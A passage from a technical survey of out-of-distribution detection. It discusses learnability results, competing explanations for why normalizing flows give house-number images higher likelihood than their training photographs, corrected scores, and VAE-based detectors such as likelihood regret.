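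Fang and colleagues also give more useful conditions. If there are only finitely many candidate ID distributions on a bounded input space, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one rule is nearly optimal for the ID data and every OOD distribution that could accompany it. Another positive result assumes that an error-free rule exists, the model class has finite capacity, and an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ with respect to a fixed finite measure. The last condition is a looser form of Bishop's assumption. An error-free rule excludes overlap between ID and OOD data, so the OOD density is between $2/b$ and $2b$ wherever OOD inputs occur, which makes it uniform up to a constant factor.

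The negative results have counterparts for AUROC, a metric that doesn't depend on a threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves them both with and without overlap. The 2022 paper leaves open whether detection is feasible for near-OOD data, where some overlap is plausible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found the outlook somewhat better under a weaker definition. Fang and colleagues ask for one sample size that works for every domain in the set, which is known as uniform learnability. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may keep drawing ID samples until it has enough, and the number can depend on the domain. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained these results for distributions that do not overlap:

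| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| ID and OOD data more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded diameter |
| ID or OOD density changes at a limited rate (Hölder continuity) | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded diameter |
| ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

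The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The positive results come from a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any domain consistent with the sample. When the two distributions are more than $\tau$ apart, the procedure accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training point and flags the rest. This detector measures the distance to the nearest neighbour without estimating a density.

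Distances, like densities, depend on coordinates. A continuous invertible map can shrink a gap of $\tau$ to almost nothing, bend a convex region or make a gently varying density steep. Any such map with a continuous inverse preserves non-overlap, but the first row of the table shows that this assumption alone is too weak to make detection learnable. The assumptions in the table that do make it learnable therefore have to hold in a particular representation, which someone must choose or train.

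## Normalizing flows on raw inputs and the dispute over why they fail

A normalizing flow computes its density exactly, so approximation error in the likelihood cannot explain its failures as a detector. Yet flows trained on photographs assign higher likelihood to many images that look nothing like their training data than to the training data itself. Researchers have proposed five main explanations since 2018, and most imply a way to correct the score.

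### How a coupling layer works

Flows for images usually consist of the affine coupling layers introduced earlier. Call the part of the input that a layer copies $x_a$ and the part that it changes $x_b$. The shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ come from a neural network that reads only $x_a$:

$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big)\odot e^{s(x_a)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To invert the layer, read $x_a$ off $y_a$, run the same network on it again, and solve for $x_b = y_b \odot e^{-s(x_a)} - t(x_a)$. Nobody has to invert the network itself, so it can be as complicated as one likes. For example, suppose the input is $(2, 5)$ and the network returns $t = -4$ and $s = \ln 3$ when it reads the 2. The layer outputs $(2, 3)$, since $(5-4)\times 3 = 3$, and the inverse recovers $3/3 + 4 = 5$.

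The layer's Jacobian matrix is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ \partial y_b/\partial x_a & \mathrm{diag}(e^{s}) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower-left block holds the derivatives of the neural network, which take a lot of computation. But the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so this block does not affect it, and $\log|\det| = \sum_i s_i$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, computing the determinant of a general matrix takes around 3,072³, or 29 billion, operations. A coupling layer that changes half of the entries needs about 1,500 additions.

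A single layer leaves half of its input untouched, so flows alternate the halves. RealNVP, an early flow of this type, uses a checkerboard of pixels in some layers. Its successor Glow also mixes the colour channels between coupling layers with a small invertible matrix. The log-determinants of all the layers add up, which gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\log p_Z(f(x))}_{\text{latent term}} + \underbrace{\log\left|\det \tfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}_{\text{volume term}}.$$

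### House numbers score higher than the training data

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained small Glow models on four image datasets and measured bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood.

| Flow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
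| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at a typical SVHN image is roughly $10^{994}$ times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 image. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the gap is about 880 bits per image.

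The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of CIFAR-10's, so outliers do not cause the gap. A flow trained on CelebA (photographs of faces) also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA. A flow trained on ImageNet did the same for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR sets. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, also failed on the two pairs in the table. However, a flow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow.

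Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap almost unchanged, and early stopping could not have prevented it, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

Splitting the likelihood into its two terms seemed to show that the volume term caused the problem. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues then removed the scales $s$ from the coupling layers, which makes the volume term the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

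For this constant-volume flow they could estimate the gap. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the mean image, which is nearly the same for the two datasets. The first-order terms then cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\!\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\big\}.$$

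The variances of SVHN's three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because a Gaussian's log-density curves downwards, SVHN's lower variance gives it a higher average log-likelihood, whatever the flow's parameters. Nalisnick and colleagues concede that the approximation is crude, but when they tested it by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose as predicted.

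### High density without mass

Density is probability mass per unit of volume, so a small enough region can have very high density and still hold almost no mass. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that SVHN lies in such a region. This would explain why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers even though it assigns them high density.

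Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the centre. The log-density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by half the squared distance, which is 1,536 nats or about 2,200 bits, yet in practice no sample falls near the centre. Similarly, an all-black image has the highest density of any input tested on the FashionMNIST flow, but the flow never generates it.

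The corrected score is the typicality test described earlier, applied to a batch. For $M$ inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training set. The threshold comes from resampling many batches of the same size from held-out ID data and taking a high quantile of their $\hat\epsilon$ values.

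With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and every ten-image SVHN batch, and wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But most applications need a decision about one input at a time, and in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object that a batch is rarely all ID or all OOD.

The test also fails when OOD inputs have likelihoods typical of the training data. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces. The same problem occurred with PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts.

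The high-density region does not seem to be the centre of the latent Gaussian. A variant of the test that measures how far an input's latent code lies from the shell detected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images. Even an image whose code was exactly at the centre would gain only about 2,200 bits over a typical sample, well short of the 3,300-bit gap. The rest would have to come from the volume term, where Nalisnick and colleagues found SVHN's advantage in 2018.

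Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue that if likelihood tests fail because regions of high density can hold little probability mass, the failure need not mean that the model is wrong. They propose another test based on the typical set.

### The low entropy of simple images

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. If $P_\theta$ is the fitted model and $Q$ is the distribution of some test data, then

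$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The KL term measures how badly the model fits $Q$, while the entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out $Q$ is and does not depend on the model. A dataset with low entropy can therefore get a high average likelihood from a model that fits it poorly.

A Gaussian example shows that this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose ID and OOD inputs have the same mean, but the standard deviation in every dimension is 1 for ID inputs and ½ for OOD inputs. Per dimension, ID inputs have an entropy of 2.05 bits and a KL term of zero. OOD inputs have an entropy of 1.05 bits and a KL term of 0.46 bits. Their total of 1.51 bits is lower, so they have a higher log-likelihood on average. In one dimension the AUROC is 30%, as before. As dimensions are added, the total difference grows faster than the random variation. In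 3,072 dimensions, a bound that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive from Chebyshev's inequality shows that the OOD input has the higher likelihood in more than 99.8% of pairs.

The table of bits per dimension allows a rough estimate for real images. A flow's score on test data from its own training distribution is an upper limit on the entropy of that data, and a fair estimate if the fit is good. This puts the entropy at about 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.06 for SVHN, a difference of 1.41 that improves SVHN's score relative to CIFAR-10's. The CIFAR-10 flow's poorer fit to SVHN worsens SVHN's score by only $2.389 - 2.057 = 0.33$. Subtracting this from the entropy difference gives the observed gap of 1.07. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves ran no experiments, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

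Their argument favours likelihood ratios. If $r$ is the density of a reference model $R$, then the average of $\log p_\theta(x) - \log r(x)$ over $Q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$, and the entropy cancels. Two earlier corrections have this form:

- Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed background statistics for the high likelihoods. Their reference is a second model trained on ID inputs with added noise. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the noise should harm the background less than the foreground, so the two models agree about the background and its contribution cancels. They reported much better detection on images and on genomic sequences.
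- Joan Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used a standard image compressor such as PNG as the reference. The score adds the length of the compressed file in bits to the log-likelihood in bits. For the flow above, CIFAR-10 regains the lead on average if its files are more than 3,300 bits, or about 410 bytes, longer than SVHN's.

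In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested both corrections on their own flows, measuring performance by AUROC.

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
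| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 63.9% | 9.9% |

The corrections improve detection on the first three pairs, where plain likelihood fails, but worsen it on the other three. One possible reason is that when the OOD images are more complex than the in-distribution images, their higher entropy lowers their likelihood. This makes them easier to detect, and a likelihood ratio removes the effect. Papers often leave out the pairs on which likelihood already works, so their results don't show that the corrections can make detection worse.

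### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failure to the flow's architecture. They prove that maximum likelihood does not determine which inputs get low density. Given any bounded density, any training set and any finite set of OOD points, there is another density with the same values on the training set and arbitrarily high values on the OOD points. They construct it by leaving the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training points, which hold little probability mass, and moving the remaining mass into even smaller balls around the OOD points. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the flow's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns.

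Coupling layers assign higher likelihoods to images with predictable pixels. If the last layer predicts a pixel $x_b$ from its neighbours as $-t$, with error $e$, the latent value is $e\cdot e^{s}$, and the pixel contributes $s - \tfrac12 e^2 e^{2s}$ to the log-likelihood, up to a constant. The best scale is $e^{s} = 1/|e|$, giving a contribution of $-\ln|e| - \tfrac12$. If the network can anticipate the size of its errors, halving them gains one bit per predicted pixel. With a checkerboard mask, every missing pixel has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour, and this holds for house numbers at least as much as for photographs of dogs.

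Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of the layers and found that flows trained on clothing filled in the missing pixels of digits as accurately as those of clothing. They also found that the scales were largest on flat patches of colour, which would explain why SVHN gains likelihood through the volume term and why uniform images score highest.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a mask that hides the top or bottom half of the image, so that most of a hidden pixel's neighbours are hidden too. By the second layer, the flow could still reconstruct half of a digit it had never seen. The first layer had encoded the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this coupling-layer co-adaptation.

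If this explanation is right, changing the flow should improve detection with the likelihood still used as the score. One change is a mask that sends information through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. Another is a narrow bottleneck inside the network that computes $s$ and $t$. With either change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST a lower average likelihood than clothing. For flows trained on CelebA, both changes improved the ranking of faces, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

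Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows separated the two, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure. High dimension alone does not explain it either. They also fitted flows to the 1,792 features that EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, outputs for each image. That is more than half the number of values in the image itself, yet flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA had AUROCs close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC was 73%, which is still poor but far better than on pixels. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information EfficientNet learned from its large labelled dataset.

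The evidence is strong for coupling layers, but Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that the explanation extends to other flows. PixelCNN and VAEs fail on the same dataset pairs without coupling layers, so their bias must work through some other mechanism.

### Errors in the fitted density

Zhang and colleagues hold that the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at an image of a house number, so a model that assigns such an image high density is wrong.

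They also criticise the opposite view, that SVHN's house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. If the two datasets overlapped, no detector could separate them perfectly, and an inaccurate model could detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. For example, a model whose density is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ would describe the ID data poorly but rank inputs optimally. The typical set is also an arbitrary choice, since many other sets contain most of the probability mass.

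A badly fitted density can peak where there is no data. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) give a one-dimensional example in which the maximum-likelihood Gaussian peaks at zero, although zero is highly atypical of the data. They note that researchers choose between models by their likelihood on held-out ID data, which does not measure the density elsewhere.

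A model can be wrong by 3,300 bits per image and still generate good samples, because the misplaced probability mass can be minuscule. For example, a model might score 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and give house numbers zero density. Moving a share of $10^{-100}$ of its mass to SVHN, distributed as in the flow trained on SVHN, would barely change the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. SVHN images would then score only 332 bits worse than under their own flow, or 0.11 per dimension. That puts them at 2.17 bits per dimension, a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images get. Nobody would ever draw a house number from this model, and no set of held-out CIFAR-10 images would expose the mistake.

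This supports the claim by Zhang and colleagues that even a minimal estimation error can ruin detection. It also makes their explanation hard to test, since a model can be almost perfect by every ID measure and still fail. They suggest that when scores inspired by the typical set work, it is because they happen to correct for estimation error. Their account does not explain why the misplaced probability mass ends up on images of house numbers instead of somewhere harmless.

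### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a flow can give simple images a high density while almost never generating them. Natural images lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension than the space of all pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can vary while staying on such a surface. Simpler images have fewer of these directions, so the flow can squeeze them into a smaller volume.

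Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component has weight $1-\delta$ and forms a thin sheet, extending a distance $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller distance $\varepsilon$ in the third. The OOD component has weight $\delta$ and forms a thread, extending $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The density is higher on the thread whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it is about ten times higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. If the OOD component were the higher-dimensional one, it would need a large probability mass to have a higher density, and the model would generate OOD images. This accounts for the asymmetry between datasets.

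Their score accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate this dimension by counting the singular values of the Jacobian from latent code to image that exceed a cutoff, since moving the latent code in the remaining directions barely changes the image. They set the cutoff using only the training data.

On the flows in the table above, the two thresholds together reach 93.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 95.1% for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and they match plain likelihood on the pairs where likelihood already worked. CIFAR-10 against CelebA improves only to 65.5%. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, gave similar results. These figures are somewhat optimistic because many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the best pair at each rate.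 A user without OOD data would have to choose a pair without knowing which is best.

They disagree with Zhang and colleagues about poor fit, because their flows also gave OOD images higher likelihoods than the flows' own samples. This shows that regions of such high density hold little mass under the model, but not that the model is accurate, since the $10^{-100}$ mixture above would behave the same way.

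### Noise and velocity fields: the 2026 methods

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Donghwan Kim and Hyunsoo Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images only. If SVHN images get high likelihoods because their entropy is low, adding noise should lower those likelihoods. The AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from near zero to almost 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

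A real detector has no labels showing which inputs to disturb, so Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to the ID data. It extracts each input's features with a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet and finds their highest cosine similarity, $\lambda$, to the stored features of the ID data. The noise has standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$, and the score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. Kim and Yoon compared this score with earlier ones on ResFlow, a flow built from residual layers instead of coupling layers. The table gives AUROC for six of their ten pairs.

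| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | Ratio | Added noise | $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6% | 88.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 63.5% | 36.3% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 88.0% | 77.0% | 88.1% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
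| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 60.8% | 57.4% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 96.9% | 34.1% | 8.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The improvement is hard to attribute to the flow because, as the last column shows, similarity alone does as well or better on nine of the ten pairs and trails by only 0.03 percentage points on the tenth. In another variant, the flow's input is noise of the chosen strength without the image, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 99.4%. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not content, determines a flow's likelihood. A simpler interpretation is that the classifier does the detection by setting the amount of noise, and the flow only measures that amount.

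To show that the flow contributes something, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that separate ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 76%. The combined score reached 81.6% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. But plain likelihood reaches 99.7% on that pair, so adding the random numbers made detection much worse than using the flow alone.

The comparison lends some support to an architectural cause. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, a standard example of the failure, ResFlow's plain likelihood scores 88.0% and the flow of Kamkari and colleagues scores 7.3%. The two experiments also used different image preprocessing, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap.

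Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look at the path an input takes through the flow. A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with a velocity field $v(x,t)$ that carries noise at time 0 to data at time 1. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right) dt,$$

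where the integral of the trace, taken along the path from $x_0$ to $x_1$, plays the part of the volume term. One can estimate the trace cheaply by multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors. Modern training encourages straight paths between noise and data, so Cao and colleagues propose running an input backwards to noise and measuring how far its path bends.

They tested this on mispronounced speech sounds in recordings of 78 children, using a public speech-synthesis model and scoring each sound in the context of the whole utterance. Scores that compared two conditions of the model did best. The likelihood reached an AUROC of 66.8%, and the cosine similarity between the actual path and a straight one reached 73.8%. Distance from the latent shell, the continuous counterpart of a typicality test, fell below chance at 39.1%. Without the comparison between conditions, the likelihood reached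 64.1% and the cosine score was close to chance at 51.6%. A system based on speech recognition reached 91.5%. These results suggest that the bending of paths carries some information that the likelihood misses, but the evidence so far comes from a single speech task.

### Which explanations are compatible

The entropy identity holds for every model with a density, so it cannot conflict with the other explanations, but it also cannot explain the failure by itself. If SVHN and CIFAR-10 never overlap, a perfect CIFAR-10 model would have an infinite KL term for SVHN, and the expected log-likelihood of SVHN images would be minus infinity however low their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that model fit may therefore be part of the problem. The identity does not explain why the CIFAR-10 flow's likelihood for SVHN is only 0.33 bits per dimension worse than that of a flow trained on SVHN.

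Local pixel correlations can explain this, because much of what a flow learns from photographs also applies to house numbers. Intrinsic dimension then explains how the flow can give house numbers such a high density without generating them. For this reason, Kamkari and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues. Both accounts are also compatible with what Zhang and colleagues call misestimation, since an architectural bias can make an estimate wrong.

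The conflict is over whether a perfect density model would also fail. The 2019 typicality paper concerns the model's own typical set and takes no position on this. Later work applied the idea to the true data distribution, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, their view that a perfect model would succeed is more plausible, because the opposing argument requires a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs to sometimes produce images of house numbers. For near-OOD pairs, where the two distributions are more likely to overlap, entropy and typicality could matter even with a perfect model.

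If flows fail because the fitted density is inaccurate, a better architecture could make plain likelihood work. If the true density is itself high on OOD inputs, improving the flow will not help, and the detector needs a different score or representation. Of the scores above, only the likelihood ratio between two densities also avoids the dependence on pixel coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh identified, but its results vary the most across dataset pairs.

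## Variational autoencoders: likelihood, reconstruction and the latent code

Unlike a normalizing flow, a variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs its input from a much shorter code. A detector can therefore score an input by its reconstruction error and the position of its code, as well as by its likelihood. Each score misses some OOD inputs, and because the likelihood adds the other two together, it can miss inputs that one of them would detect alone.

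### The evidence lower bound

The lower bound that VAE training maximises is known as the evidence lower bound, after the statistical term "evidence" for $p(x)$. To derive it, start from $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$, which holds for every code $z$. Multiply and divide by the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$, take the logarithm and average over codes drawn from $q$. The left-hand side does not depend on $z$, so

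$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\mathcal{L}(x)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The KL term is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. The gap between them is this KL term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution over codes that could have produced $x$. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ splits the bound into the two terms given earlier, the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction minus $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$.

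For a decoder that outputs a Gaussian with mean $g(z)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the reconstruction term is the average of $-\|x-g(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The other term measures how much the code reveals about the input. If the encoder gives coordinate $j$ a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, this term is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \log s_j^2\big).$$

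A latent coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it carries no information because its distribution is always the same. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds 1.8 nats, and moving the mean to 2 adds another 2 nats.

The two terms differ so much in size that an unusual code has little effect on the total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while its code might have 100. Under the prior, a code at the centre has a log-density 50 nats (72 bits) higher than one at the typical distance of 10. By comparison, the bound rises by 307 bits if the decoder predicts the pixels better by 0.1 bits per dimension.

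### What each score can miss

The bound can be loose, so researchers often draw $K$ codes from the encoder and compute

$$\log \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x)}.$$

This importance-weighted estimate approaches $\log p(x)$ as $K$ grows. If the encoder gave the exact posterior, every ratio in the sum would equal $p(x)$ and a single sample would be enough. But a better estimate does not help if the likelihood itself ranks inputs badly. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that VAEs, like flows, assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 19.3%.

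Detection by reconstruction error assumes that a model trained only on ID data will reconstruct other data badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, includes such a score but cautions that expressive autoencoders can also reconstruct OOD inputs with low error. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed house numbers well, as did one trained on clothing with digits.

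One can also score the code alone, by its density under the prior or under the averaged encoder distribution, which is the mean of $q(z \mid x)$ over the training inputs. Training brings these two distributions closer but does not make them equal, and the difference can matter even when their means and variances nearly match. Suppose the training data form two tight clusters in the plane, around $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The encoder returns the first coordinate, and the decoder maps a code $z$ to $(z,0)$. The training codes then lie around $-1$ and $1$, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1 around each, including the encoder's noise. Their overall mean is 0 and their variance is 1.01, almost the same as the prior's.

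| Input | Code | Density under prior | Density under averaged encoder | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, ID | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$, OOD | 0 | 0.40 | about $10^{-21}$ | 1 |
| $(0,0)$, OOD | 0 | 0.40 | about $10^{-21}$ | 0 |
| $(1,1)$, OOD | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 1 |
| $(4,0)$, OOD | 4 | 0.0001 | about 0 | 0 |

Two of the OOD inputs are encoded exactly at the centre of the prior, where its density is highest, although no training code lies nearby. The prior density detects only $(4,0)$. Reconstruction error detects the two points off the horizontal axis, and the averaged encoder density detects everything except $(1,1)$, which has the same code as an ID input. Reconstruction error and the averaged encoder density are the only pair of scores that together detect all four OOD inputs.

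Real VAEs show a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance of the latent code as an out-of-distribution score. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, it separated MNIST fairly well (AUROC 87.7%). With one trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 27.9% for SVHN and 2.7% for MNIST, so MNIST digits almost always had a smaller distance than CIFAR-10 images.

Replacing the single Gaussian with several is one way to bring the prior closer to the actual codes. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) defines the ID region as a mixture of Gaussians centred on learned prototypes. The method combines distance, likelihood and reconstruction, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on common benchmarks and a large railway dataset.

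### Likelihood regret

If the likelihood is misleading, one can instead ask how well the encoder did its job on a particular input. The encoder has learned to produce good codes for ID inputs, and it may do worse on anything else. Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, by gradient steps, until the bound for that one input stops rising. Likelihood regret is the improvement,

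$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal{L}(x;q) - \mathcal{L}(x;q_{\text{enc}}),$$

and a large improvement suggests an OOD input. By the identity above, $\log p(x)$ appears in both bounds and cancels, leaving only the difference between two KL terms. The score therefore does not depend on how high the density is. It also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection for a given VAE, because a change of pixel coordinates adds the same Jacobian term to both bounds.

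In practice, Xiao and colleagues evaluate both configurations with the importance-weighted estimate. This works only with a limited number of samples, because with unlimited samples both estimates would converge to $\log p(x)$ and the regret would go to zero.

The table gives AUROC for their VAEs, alongside the two likelihood-ratio corrections designed for other models.

| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Regret | Complexity correction (PNG) | Background ratio |
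|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 20.1% | 98.8% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 19.3% | 87.5% | 91.2% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 46.5% | 71.4% | 64.1% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (scenes) | 49.4% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 / random noise | 100% | 99.4% | 3.2% | 100% |

Regret is the only corrected score here that never falls below chance, though it is not always the best. The complexity correction fails on noise because noise hardly compresses and so receives a large bonus. A flow usually assigns noise a likelihood low enough to outweigh that bonus, but a VAE's likelihoods for different datasets lie closer together, so the bonus outweighs the difference. Photographs of faces and scenes remain difficult for every score, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures similar to CIFAR-10's.

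The decoder has to stay fixed, because a free decoder can fit any single image, ID or not. Optimising it along with the encoder lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 19.5%. With the decoder fixed, the narrow code limits how much optimisation can raise an input's likelihood. Computing the regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as the likelihood estimate, but it requires an optimisation for every input.

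### Comparing the levels of a hierarchy

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes $z_1, \dots, z_L$. The top code, $z_L$, has a fixed prior, each lower code depends on the one above, and the decoder produces the image from $z_1$. The lower layers tend to encode edges and textures, and the higher layers tend to encode features closer to the image's content.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one hierarchical VAE on clothing and another on digits, then showed both models the same images. The two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and much less in the later ones. So the clothing model already has the low-level features it needs to reconstruct a digit. The KL term does not help much to detect the digit as out-of-distribution, because it sums over latent coordinates and the low layers have by far the most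 of them.

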